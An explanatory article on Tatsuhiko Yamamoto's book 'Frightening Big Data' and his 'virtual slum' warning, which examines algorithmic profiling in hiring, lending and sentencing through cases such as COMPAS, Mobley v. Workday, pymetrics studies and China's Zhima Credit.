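# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto's "Frightening Big Data" (おそろしいビッグデータ) and its warning of a "virtual slum"

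## The book and its central scenario: a job applicant shut out by scores

In November 2017 Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional scholar and professor at Keio University Law School, published *おそろしいビッグデータ* ("Frightening Big Data"), a 198-page paperback, number 642 in the Asahi Shinsho series. The subtitle refers to the risks of a "hyper-categorised AI society" (超類型化AI社会), Yamamoto's name for a society that judges people by the groups computers sort them into. He warns that such a society could produce a "virtual slum" (バーチャル・スラム), his best-known term for the people whom low scores shut out of many areas of life and who can't find out why or recover.

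The sorting relies on profiling, which Yamamoto defines, following the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as automated processing of personal data to analyse or predict something about a person, such as performance at work, finances, health, reliability or movements. A computer first searches many people's records for patterns. One pattern in the book links a few purchases made around the same time to pregnancy. The computer then compares one person's data with the pattern and produces a prediction, often as a score, which is a number or grade that others use to decide how to treat that person. The prediction really describes a segment, a group of people with similar data. If eight in ten members of a segment repay their loans, every member gets the same 80%, including those who will not repay.

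Yamamoto still wants people to use big data and AI. Jun Saijō (2025) quotes him on this in *ビッグデータやＡＩを正しく恐れよう* ("Let Us Fear Big Data and AI Correctly"), a reading guide for engineering students at Kindai University. On page 19, Yamamoto writes that people can use these technologies properly only once they know their hidden face. On page 28, he calls big data frightening and, immediately afterwards, wonderful. On page 30, he calls for "restrained" use, with the values in the constitution as the measure of restraint.

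In one of the book's scenarios, a man in his thirties who worries about his weight looks up diet products online. A health-food company that tracks his browsing and location asks a news portal to show him, and no one else, stories about the dangers of metabolic syndrome for several days. When his behaviour shows that he has become more anxious, the company sends him advertisements for diet food.

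In that case the company wants the man as a customer, whereas the term "virtual slum" describes people nobody wants. Yamamoto explained it through the story of a student called X.

### The story of X

The story appears in *プロファイリングの法的諸論点（試論）* ("Legal Issues in Profiling: A Tentative Essay"), a paper Yamamoto presented on 20 December 2017 to a study group at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. He repeated it almost word for word in *憲法調和的なAI社会は可能か？* ("Is an AI Society in Harmony with the Constitution Possible?"), his slides for a ministry panel.

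X, a fourth-year university student, applies to Y, a telecommunications company. Y uses an AI profiling system to predict which new graduates will suit it, and keeps secret what data the system uses and how it weights them. Y rejects X. X then learns that the system uses data from well beyond the application form, such as social media, and starts to wonder what lowered the score, perhaps being "friends" online with a citizen activist or having "liked" a photograph of a foreign dissident several years earlier.

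X still wants to work for Y and applies again after a year of working in a fast-food restaurant, but Y sends another rejection. X then tries companies B and C, which use the same system as Y, and they refuse too. X asks Y how the AI reached its decision, and Y declines to say, citing trade secrets among other reasons. With no idea what to improve, X drifts between low-paid part-time jobs at employers that do not use AI profiling.

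At 30, after studying business alone, X applies online to bank D for a loan to start a company. D also uses AI, here to predict repayment and creditworthiness, and turns X down without giving a reason. X cannot tell whether the years of low-paid work or something else caused the refusal. Over the next few years, every organisation that uses such a system shuts X out, and X comes to feel like an inferior being. X discovers that many others are in the same position and that together they form a "slum" in virtual space. But contact with them on social media is rumoured to lower a person's scores further, so X avoids the only people who would understand. Then a health-management organisation that monitors its users' daily records sends a message to X's phone saying that X appears to be depressed and should take care, and X loses what will to live was left.

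Yamamoto credits the diet scenario to his book, and the story of X to *The Scored Society*, a 2014 American law review article by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, then both law professors at the University of Maryland. The article ends with a young woman who fails to find a job after college, which lowers the "employability" score that employers consult. She takes part-time work in a fast-food restaurant, and her credit score falls below 600 (on a scale from 300 to 850) without her knowledge, perhaps because of inferences from low-paid jobs. Companies that rate talent label her a "non-innovator" and "waste", and she never gets full-time work. Yamamoto expanded this one-paragraph story by adding the employers who share a system, the refusal to explain, the worry about political friendships, the rumour and the message about depression.

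Employers and lenders in Japan were already adopting the kinds of tool described in the scenario. Yamamoto's paper lists two examples, though neither shows anyone in X's position. The telecommunications company SoftBank was using IBM's Watson system in graduate recruitment. Mizuho Bank and SoftBank also planned to score applicants for personal loans from their bank transactions and phone payments, with a loan in as little as 30 minutes.

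### How the lock-out works

Four things in the story turn X's first rejection into the permanent exclusion of a "virtual slum". Employers share a scoring system and keep it secret, earlier failures may affect later scores, and contact with other low scorers may carry a penalty.

When firms share a score, they can all wrongly reject the same people. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 suitable people apply to the same five firms, and each firm wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the firms make their mistakes independently, on average only one of the 100,000 applicants is rejected by all five. If the firms use the same score and the same pass mark, all five reject the same 10,000 people.

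| How the five firms judge | Pass at no firm | Pass at some firms | Pass at all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm judges independently | 1 | 40,950 | 59,049 |
| Three share a score, two judge independently | 100 | 27,000 | 72,900 |
| All five share a score | 10,000 | 0 | 90,000 |

Every row has the same number of wrongful rejections, 50,000, and an audit of any one firm would find the same 10% error rate as before. When the firms share a score, most applicants are better off because 90% are never wrongly rejected, but the other 10% receive all the wrongful rejections.

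Relying on the same data can also repeat a mistake over time. If a recruiter assessed applicants like X afresh a year later, with the same 10% chance of a mistake, only one suitable person in a hundred would be rejected both times. A score based on much the same data, however, will probably come out much the same. All this depends on how much the scores overlap. Two firms can buy the same software but set different weights or pass marks, and then some of the people rejected by one will get through at the other. Yamamoto's story is at its bleakest because B and C use "the same" system as Y, with no such variation.

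Secrecy stops X from finding the mistake, if there is one. Citron and Pasquale consider an argument for secrecy, that people who know what raises a score can fake it. They concede that some indicators of good credit would lose their value if everyone knew about them, but reply that the signals in credit scoring are hard to fabricate. That is true of paying bills on time for years, but the reply is weaker for the kind of data that troubles X, because anyone can delete a "like" in a second.

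Exclusion spreads from the job market to lending because one score feeds into the next. Citron and Pasquale's version states outright that the young woman's failure to find work lowered her employability score, while in the other version X only suspects that the low-paid jobs led to the refusal of the loan. The penalty for association is even less certain, since X has heard of it only as a rumour. But people who cannot check how a score works have to act on whatever they believe about it, so X's fear of a penalty keeps the excluded apart whether or not any bank or employer applies one.

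Sharing does the most damage of the four. If five firms used different secret scores, nearly every suitable applicant would still get a job somewhere. If all five shared one score, one in ten would be shut out on the first day, even if the score were published, although they would then at least have something to dispute. The scenario also assumes that hardly any good employers remain outside the system. X finds only badly paid work at places without AI profiling. If enough decent employers still read applications themselves, X would find a decent job after the second rejection.

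### Segments and respect for the individual

Yamamoto treats the virtual slum as a constitutional problem, separate from the better-known worry that algorithms repeat old discrimination by race or sex. As far as the story reveals, X belongs to no historically disadvantaged group, but the scores create a new disadvantaged group. Yamamoto believes this threatens both the guarantee of equality in Article 14 of Japan's constitution and the principle in Article 13 that each person be respected as an individual.

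In a 2017 article, *個人主義とセグメント主義の相剋(覚書)* ("The Conflict between Individualism and Segmentism: A Memorandum"), Yamamoto objects to calling services that rely on profiling "personalised". The word suggests respect for the individual, but profiling yields only a probable judgment about a person, based on the group, or segment, to which the data assign them. He proposes "segmentisation" instead, and expects the new term to greatly affect the legal order.

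In the ministry paper, Yamamoto writes that before the modern era, a person's status quickly and efficiently settled in advance what others thought of them and how they would live. Modern respect for the individual takes more time and money, because someone has to look at each person's circumstances, but it lets people shape their own lives. Closing off a person's possibilities in advance because of a probability, he writes, uses the latest technology to drag people back into a "premodern" world.

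Yamamoto sees two ways that a probability can come to be treated as a final judgment. People may mistake the score for the real person because it looks scientific, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Or they may understand that it is only a probability and still treat it as final, because looking further takes too much work. Better training might correct the mistake, but it wouldn't reduce that work, so a recruiter with thousands of applications would still have a strong reason to stop at the score.

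The comparison with inherited status is inexact, because a peasant's son could not leave the rank he was born into, whereas a person's segment can change when the data change. More data also make segments narrower, and one could argue that a narrow enough segment comes close to respecting the individual. Yamamoto replies that because predictions improve with more data, whoever makes them has a standing reason to collect more of a person's past and keep it longer, so the past increasingly burdens that person. X is worse off than the peasant's son in one respect, since the son at least knew his rank and the reason for it.

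The other half of the constitutional argument concerns the black box, a scoring system whose data and weights are hidden from the people it scores. People who do not know what counted against them cannot contest it or improve. Yamamoto calls the result an absurd downfall, as in Kafka. He adds that people lose the ability to play a part, which he connects with the modern idea of personality. An applicant can prepare for an interview and decide what to show there, but cannot do the same for an assessment that might draw on anything they have ever done online.

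Yamamoto disputes the view that a constitution binds only the state, which would make it irrelevant to private businesses such as Y and D. In his preface to *AIと憲法* ("AI and the Constitution"), a volume he edited in 2018, he writes that the constitution also obliges the state to act so that constitutional principles hold in the market. Akemi Yokota highlights this passage in her 2019 review of the book, *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学* ("Public Law for Keeping Efficiency and Economic Rationality in Moderation"). On Yamamoto's view, X's complaint is addressed mainly to the legislature, which has left Y and D free to score people as they like.

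### Two Supreme Court decisions

Yamamoto cites two decisions, neither of them about computers, to show that Japanese law already recognises some of what X has lost.

The first, from 1994, concerned a man imprisoned for his part in a 1964 fight with two US Marines in Okinawa, then under American rule. One of the Marines died. After his release the man moved to Tokyo, drove for a bus company and married, without telling his employer or his wife about the conviction. A juror from his trial then published his real name in a prize-winning non-fiction book, *Gyakuten* ("Reversal"). The Supreme Court of Japan upheld an award of 500,000 yen against the juror. It held that people who have served their sentence have an interest in keeping the peace of their new life and in rehabilitation without harm from disclosure of the conviction, whether by a public agency or a private individual. Yamamoto asks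 whether the judgment contains the beginnings of a freedom to start life again, and speaks of a need to release people from "data stigma".

The judgment supports Yamamoto's view that a person's past should not follow them for ever, but it falls well short of establishing a right against scoring. The court was weighing one man's interest against an author's freedom of expression, and it allowed for disclosure where a case has historical meaning or the person holds a public position. Y, by contrast, uses old data privately and publishes nothing about X. It could also claim interests of its own, such as choosing whom to employ.

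In its 2013 decision, the Supreme Court of Japan considered a Civil Code rule that gave a child born outside marriage half the inheritance of a child born within it. The court held that the rule had violated Article 14 of the Constitution since 2001 at the latest, because the law could no longer disadvantage children for something they "had no choice or chance to correct". Yamamoto uses the decision to ask whether profiling should, as a rule, exclude some information, and if so, which.

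Birth and race are clear candidates. X's case is harder, because X chose the activist friend and pressed the "like". The phrase "chance to correct" fits X better than "choice", since nobody will tell X what needs correcting, but the court was not thinking of secret scores when it wrote those words. The court was also reviewing a statute. It reached its conclusion only after a long survey of changes in family life, foreign law and treaties, none of which it considered decisive alone.

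### What automation adds

Human recruiters judge by category too. They favour certain universities, distrust career gaps and seldom explain a rejection. Advocates of scoring therefore argue that discrimination should fall if one rule for everyone replaces flawed human judgment. Citron and Pasquale, who report this argument, reply that people build their biases into the programs they write and the data they supply. Yamamoto gives the example of St George's Hospital in Britain, which used its past admissions to build an algorithm for finding good medical students. Those admissions had disadvantaged women and ethnic minorities, and the algorithm reproduced the bias. The example refutes the claim that automation is neutral, but it does not show that automation is worse than the admissions staff whose decisions it copied.

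Yamamoto identifies several things that are new about profiling. One is its scale. It uses far more data and covers more aspects of a person in finer detail, and as AI improves it will take over many of the important decisions that people now make. Another is its apparent objectivity. A recruiter's hunch is fairly easy to correct because everyone knows that it leaves things out, but a result based on masses of data, with no apparent human intuition involved, seems to leave nothing out and is therefore hard to challenge. The criteria are also impossible to foresee. An applicant may guess that a recruiter cares about grades, but would hardly guess at a link between curly fries and intelligence, one of the odd correlations that Yamamoto cites. People who cannot tell what counts may start to be careful about everything, as X does when going back over old friendships and "likes".

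Some of these answers are stronger than others. Disclosing the criteria would greatly weaken the objection that they are unforeseeable, since applicants would know about even the strange ones. Another of his examples, the correlation between cheese consumption and deaths from entanglement in bedsheets, is surely a coincidence, and an employer who relied on something like it would soon be hiring badly. The point about apparent objectivity depends on how recruiters and bank staff actually behave when they see a score. That can only be settled by observing them, and the story of X is invented, so it isn't evidence.

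The point about scale holds up best, for a reason Yamamoto leaves implicit. Human prejudice can also shut people out everywhere if enough employers share it, but where recruiters differ in their habits and blind spots, a person misjudged by one can try the next. A common score removes that protection even if it is exactly as accurate as the people it replaces. Yamamoto argues that modern profiling differs from the old kind in more than degree, but his warning does not really need that claim. In the five-firm example, replacing separate judgments with a shared one is only a change of degree, but it raises the number of suitable people rejected by all five firms from one to 10,000.

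## American cases: shopping data, sentencing and hiring

### Target's pregnancy prediction

On page 20 of the book, in a passage that Saijō quotes, Yamamoto writes that a computer might find from shopping records that women in a certain age group who buy unscented skin lotion, particular supplements and a largish bag at around the same time are likely to be pregnant. In his ministry paper he names the American retailer Target as a real case, which Charles Duhigg had reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2012. Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, found about 25 products that together yielded a pregnancy score and an estimated due date, so the company could time its coupons to the stages of a pregnancy.

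None of these purchases is sensitive by itself. Japanese law required businesses to get consent before acquiring sensitive information, such as a person's medical history or creed, but a business that infers the same facts from purchases does so without asking. Yamamoto calls this acquiring the information by a detour, and argues that the law should treat some AI profiling as acquisition.

To answer the objection that a company that guesses wrong about someone has acquired nothing, Yamamoto points to a 1964 Tokyo District Court judgment on *After the Banquet*, Yukio Mishima's novel modelled on a real politician. The court held that an account can invade privacy without being true, if ordinary people could reasonably take it for someone's private life. But that case concerned a published book, and retailers normally don't disclose their guesses. Other Japanese scholars were cautious. Katsuya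 Uga called the matter an important question of interpretation. Shizuo Fujiwara, who generally rejects Yamamoto's reading, thought it might be acceptable where a person's creed was involved.

In the popular version of the story, Target knew that a teenager was pregnant before her father did. Duhigg describes a man complaining at a shop near Minneapolis about baby coupons sent to his daughter, then apologising when he learns that she is due in August. Duhigg got the story from an employee and named neither the father nor the daughter. Even if it happened, one correct prediction is weak evidence of accuracy unless we also know how many women got the same coupons and were not pregnant. Target mixed its baby coupons with offers for things like lawnmowers, which Duhigg says was meant to avoid unsettling pregnant customers. The statistician Kaiser Fung has suggested instead that Target did this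 because it knew many of the recipients weren't pregnant.

### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

American judges were also using predictions in sentencing, where a mistake has worse consequences than an irrelevant coupon from Target. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe built to predict reoffending. According to Yamamoto, COMPAS draws on more than 130 items, including criminal record, employment, education, relatives' criminal records and beliefs, and places each defendant on a ten-point scale. Loomis scored as high risk, and the judge cited this among other reasons when sentencing him to six years in prison.

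Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS denied him due process. Northpointe kept its weights secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy, and he was judged by how other people with similar records had behaved. X has the same complaints, but Loomis, unlike X, knew that he had a score and what it was.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, even if he couldn't see how Northpointe weighed them, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score but not to treat it as decisive. It also required written warnings that Northpointe does not disclose its weights, that nobody had completed a study testing the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about minority offenders being wrongly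 classed as high risk. Another required warning, that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual, is close to Yamamoto's criticism of segments.

Yamamoto thinks these conditions matter more than the result, but he also reports a fierce objection from the *Harvard Law Review*, which argues that judges will come to rely on such a score in practice because they lack the expertise to assess it and face strong pressure to use it. The objection is a good one, because a judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority defendants still does not know by how much, so cannot correct for it.

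### The dispute over racial bias

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and three colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica tried to measure the bias. They obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| ProPublica's data | Black defendants | White defendants |
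|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the second row, which shows that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied with the last row, which shows that Black and white defendants with a medium or high score were about equally likely to reoffend.

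Both are right because of the difference in the first row, which statisticians call a difference in base rates. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in another. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend and 200 do not. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In the second group it flags 300 people, of whom 180 reoffend and 120 do not. Those 120 are 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend. The tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that an imperfect tool cannot remove every such gap at once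 while the base rates differ.

A judge can use Northpointe's measure to decide how far to trust a high score. Someone like X would want to know how likely a person who has done nothing wrong is to get a bad score, which is what ProPublica measured and what concerns Yamamoto. The base rates are also open to doubt, because ProPublica could count only the offences that led to charges. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing.

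### Missing data and copied prejudice

Yamamoto uses two other cases to explain how bias gets into a system that nobody designed to discriminate. Boston used GPS data from an app on residents' smartphones to survey road conditions. Partway through, officials realised that this would concentrate repairs in richer areas, since many people on low incomes had no smartphone. The city collected the missing data by giving the app to its own road inspectors, who drive through every district.

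St George's, a London medical school, used an admissions program that copied the prejudice of earlier selectors, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. The program agreed with the human selectors more than 90% of the time, and it marked down women and applicants with non-European names. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson wrote in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988 that the school might have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,500 applicants a year because of race or sex. But automation also helped to expose the prejudice, because investigators from the Commission for Racial Equality could read the program's weights, and they could not have inspected a human selector's thinking in the same way. Rejected applicants could also try other medical schools, which did not use the program.

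### What American law offers

American law addresses copied prejudice mainly through disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group, such as a race or sex, more than others. Federal support for this approach has weakened. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

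Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, so an American X could at least have learned why bank D refused. That duty is separate from the three main changes that the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) lists in its critique of the new rule.

X's dealings with employer Y call for a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which gives people rights over reports that others compile about them. In his 2017 paper Yamamoto noted that the Federal Trade Commission had suggested the FCRA might cover profiling for jobs, loans, insurance and housing. Companies would then have to notify people and let them dispute the results. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are testing this idea in court. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron. They allege that it gathers data from social media and other online sources and gives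 applicants no chance to correct errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they also allege that it scores applicants from 0 to 5. If they succeed, the FCRA would suit X better than discrimination law does, because a person can use it without belonging to a protected group.

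### Mobley v. Workday

The real lawsuit closest to X's story is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

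Mobley's hundred rejections are weaker evidence of a shared cause than they seem. The plaintiffs say that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If employers decided independently, an applicant with average prospects would have about one chance in 2,700 of being rejected 100 times in a row, and someone with half those prospects would have about one chance in 50. Among millions of applicants, many would be rejected that often by bad luck, so Mobley needs evidence about the software itself.

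Judge Rita Lin has ruled only on which claims can go forward, not on whether the software discriminates. In July 2024 she held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (2026) explains that Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet, who is not responsible if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40. Workday might be responsible because its tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, leaving the claim of disparate impact. In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this step as low. In June 2026 she also allowed a claim that the software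 screens out disabled people through proxy variables, data that can stand in for a trait because they correlate with it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives the example of a gap in someone's employment history.

Workday denies the claims and says its technology assesses only qualifications. On 10 November 2026 it asked the judge to refuse a class action and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also argues that each employer switches on and configures the features itself. Workday says applicants describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. If true,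 this is evidence against a shared score being the main cause. But most applicants get rejections or silence everywhere, so comparing those outcomes could easily miss a moderate difference in rejection rates. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

The applicants have had trouble getting better evidence. Strydom reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which belong to the employers, and held that Workday's bias tests of one tool are legally privileged. Even with a court case, Mobley still cannot see much of the evidence he would need. X faced a similar obstacle when Y responded to a request for an explanation by citing trade secrets.

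### How often shared algorithms reject the same people

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected again and again and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm. The algorithm had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. His case shows that X's predicament can happen, but not how often it does.

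*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for up to 330 days. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the algorithms recommended against 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because a recruiter would probably not look further.

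Among people who applied for four positions, the algorithms rejected 10% every time. If the four decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate, about 3% would have been rejected every time. Among people who applied for ten, the algorithms rejected 4% every time, when roughly one in 6,000 would be expected. Part of this gap could arise because people who find work early stop applying, so those who reach ten applications tend to be the less successful. In a second test, which avoids that problem, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52, so unlike X, nobody was shut out completely. But when the researchers limited the choice to jobs that applicants with overlapping histories had sought, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared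 with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics comes from centralised screening. But the economists had made their applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so recruiters will tend to reject the same weak candidates even if they never share a score. Bommasani's team had no measure of ability, so they cannot tell how many of the people rejected everywhere were suitable, as everyone in the five-firm example was.

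They also found racial gaps. Under a common American test, a group's pass rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions combined, Black applicants met this standard, with a pass rate of 52.5% against 58.3% for white applicants. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions drew about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. It trains the models on an employer's current staff, a method that Yamamoto warned in 2017 could pass on a workplace's existing bias.

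Regulators can use discrimination law to investigate those gaps. The law is much less useful when a shared system keeps rejecting people who have no race, sex or age in common, the kind of group Yamamoto calls a virtual slum.

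## Chinese credit scores and a Japanese defence of them

The Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba launched a commercial score, Zhima ("Sesame") Credit, in 2015 as an addition to its payment service, Alipay. People in China looked up their scores on their phones and used them to avoid paying hotel deposits, whereas American job applicants rarely see the scores that employers get about them.

Japanese readers heard of Zhima as one of several signs that China had pulled ahead in everyday technology. The Japanese government's 2018 white paper on information and communications cited a survey in which 98.3% of urban Chinese consumers had made a mobile payment in the past three months, and another in which only 6.0% of Japanese respondents used mobile payments. It described Zhima as about to change Chinese society, and reported hopes that it would reduce fraud and improve manners, along with worries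 about privacy.

In *信用スコアの課題と今後* ("Credit Scores: Problems and Prospects"), an October 2019 article for the business federation Keidanren, Yamamoto calls China an "advanced country in scoring". He expects Japanese scores to spread into many areas of life, as China's have, when predictions improve and people come to trust them.

Takehiro Oya, a legal philosopher who also teaches at Keio University, was more favourable. He describes Zhima in *個人信用スコアの社会的意義* ("The Social Significance of Personal Credit Scores", 2019). Scores run from 350 to 950 and draw on five groups of data: personal attributes such as education and income, record of keeping agreements, spending habits, connections with other people, and credit history. Users can see their total score and a chart of their results in each group, but not how any particular fact affects the score. People with good scores can book hotels and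 rent flats without a deposit, get faster and cheaper loans, and obtain foreign visas without proof of savings.

Zhima's use of data on personal connections makes the rumour that X heard about contact with low scorers more plausible. Users know that their connections affect their scores, but they cannot tell whether a particular friend is lowering theirs.

### Oya's defence

Oya starts from the problem of how strangers can trust each other. He argues that European states solved it partly by identifying untrustworthy people and shutting them out. His example is Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, whom every inn turns away because the authorities have sent word that he is a former convict. Valjean's position is much like X's, except that he knows why he is refused. In China the state never supplied that kind of trust, so libraries and hospitals demanded deposits from everyone. A score lets people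 use their own record to show that they can be trusted.

Oya considers this a gain for justice, which requires treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently. When a library charges everyone a deposit, careful borrowers have to pay it because others are dishonest. Hospitals that demand payment in advance can do much more harm, since patients who cannot pay may go without treatment. Distrusting everyone may even encourage cheating, because people gain little from being honest if nobody will believe them.

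Oya then answers several objections. He argues that a score that is always on display is nothing new in principle, because lenders and insurers already assess people. Some people will dislike seeing their score, but others will enjoy raising it, as if playing a game on their phone. Zhima offers tips for doing so, such as paying utility bills on time, and Oya counts this as a form of accountability. He sees no violation of John Stuart Mill's principle that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, since the rewards encourage good behaviour without compelling it.

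Oya expects competition to deal with irrational discrimination. A company that judged its staff by blood type or star sign would waste talent and fall behind its rivals, and Zhima has a rival in Tencent's credit score. He recognises that some people will score low through no fault of their own, such as those born with a disability that prevents them from earning. But he thinks helping them is the state's job, and that a business may still treat them according to their scores.

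The argument about deposits is the best part of this defence, but it overlooks honest people who get low scores. Suppose that 95 of a library's 100 borrowers are honest, and that the library uses scores to waive the deposit for 90 of them and for none of the five dishonest ones. That is a large benefit to those 90 people. The remaining ten still pay, and five of them are honest. Someone paying a deposit was 95% likely to be honest before the library used scores, but is now only 50% likely to be, so anyone who sees them pay has reason to be suspicious.

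The other answers are weaker. General tips do not explain an individual result, and X could not have learned about the foreign dissident's photograph from advice to pay the electricity bill. Leaving the unlucky to the state works when they need money, but a government cannot give someone a career as easily as it can pay a benefit. Zhima is also voluntary, as WIRED UK's *The complicated truth about China's social credit system* (2022) points out, whereas X never agreed to a score. But even a voluntary score can become hard to refuse, because once most honest guests show a hotel their scores, a guest who declines looks riskier than before.

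### Where Oya and Yamamoto disagree

Oya accepts that competition will not remove profitable discrimination. Because of past injustice, Black Americans have lower incomes on average than white Americans. A bank might therefore reduce its losses by refusing Black applicants, and its competitors would have the same incentive. Banning the use of race is not enough, because a postcode can serve as a proxy for it. Oya therefore wants public regulation of suspect grounds such as race.

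Oya would have companies prove that they do not discriminate on those grounds, for instance by letting an outside auditor inspect the system in confidence, but he does not ask them to reveal all their data and how they use it. Yamamoto also sees limits to disclosure, because people adjust their behaviour to a formula they know and because algorithms can be intellectual property. But he wants the people who are scored to have a say, and points to European rules that let them contest an automated decision and learn something meaningful about its logic. Under Oya's proposal, an auditor could certify that employer Y's system was free of racial bias, but X would still not know why Y had rejected them.

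Yamamoto and Oya also disagree about whether scoring is suspect in itself. Yamamoto holds that no segment, however narrow, can capture a whole person. Oya quotes this view in *社会信用システムとデジタル・レーニズム* ("The Social Credit System and Digital Leninism"), his notes for a talk in October 2018, and compares it with the egoism of the philosopher Max Stirner, who recognised nothing above himself. Everyone may feel that "this me" is special, but Oya doubts that a general right can rest on that feeling, noting that the constitution speaks of "all of the people". He also cites the American jurist Jerome Frank, who thought that judges decide by hunch and find their reasons afterwards. If so, human decisions are black boxes too, which is a fair point against idealising recruiters. But even a reason invented afterwards gives a rejected applicant something to dispute.

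Oya's notes also discuss the virtual slum, with a question mark after the term. He answers that the market is varied because businesses gain by differing from one another, so only an enemy of all mankind would be unwelcome everywhere. This is a good answer if businesses also judge people differently, but competition between employers does not guarantee that they will use different scores. The employers that used pymetrics competed with one another and still bought their screening from the same company.

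Oya's defence depends on that choice. He wants competition law to keep scoring companies from becoming monopolies, and he rejects a general score run by the state, because nobody can leave the state for a competitor. He borrows the term "digital Leninism" from the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who applied it to the Chinese leadership's use of big data to strengthen party control. Oya argues that Lenin's party claimed to know what workers ought to want, and that a state using such a score would likewise decide what its citizens should want and steer them towards it.

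Both men fear a single score that would have consequences everywhere. Oya thinks the state is the main danger, while Yamamoto thinks private companies could produce the same result by using a score more and more widely.

### What China built

China never built the single score that Oya feared. "Such a score simply does not exist," writes Brussee in *China's social credit score*, an analysis for MERICS, the research institute that Heilmann founded. The social credit system is a fragmented set of records and lists that uses little digital technology and deals mainly with businesses. Foreign accounts often confuse it with Zhima. Oya also feared that the state might absorb commercial scores, partly because companies needed the central bank's approval to offer them, but the central bank eventually refused Zhima a credit licence.

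Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* separates four things that outsiders tend to run together.

| System | Whom it covers | What a bad result can mean | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists, such as the courts' list | People and companies that seriously break the law or defy a court | Bans on air and high-speed rail travel | Comply, or apply for repair |
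| State financial credit records | Borrowers | Trouble getting a loan | Repay, correct errors |
| Commercial scores, such as Zhima | Users who join | Deposits, slower or dearer loans | Follow the app's tips |
| City scores | Residents of 19 of about 330 cities | Lost perks and, in one city, police monitoring | Earn points, appeal |

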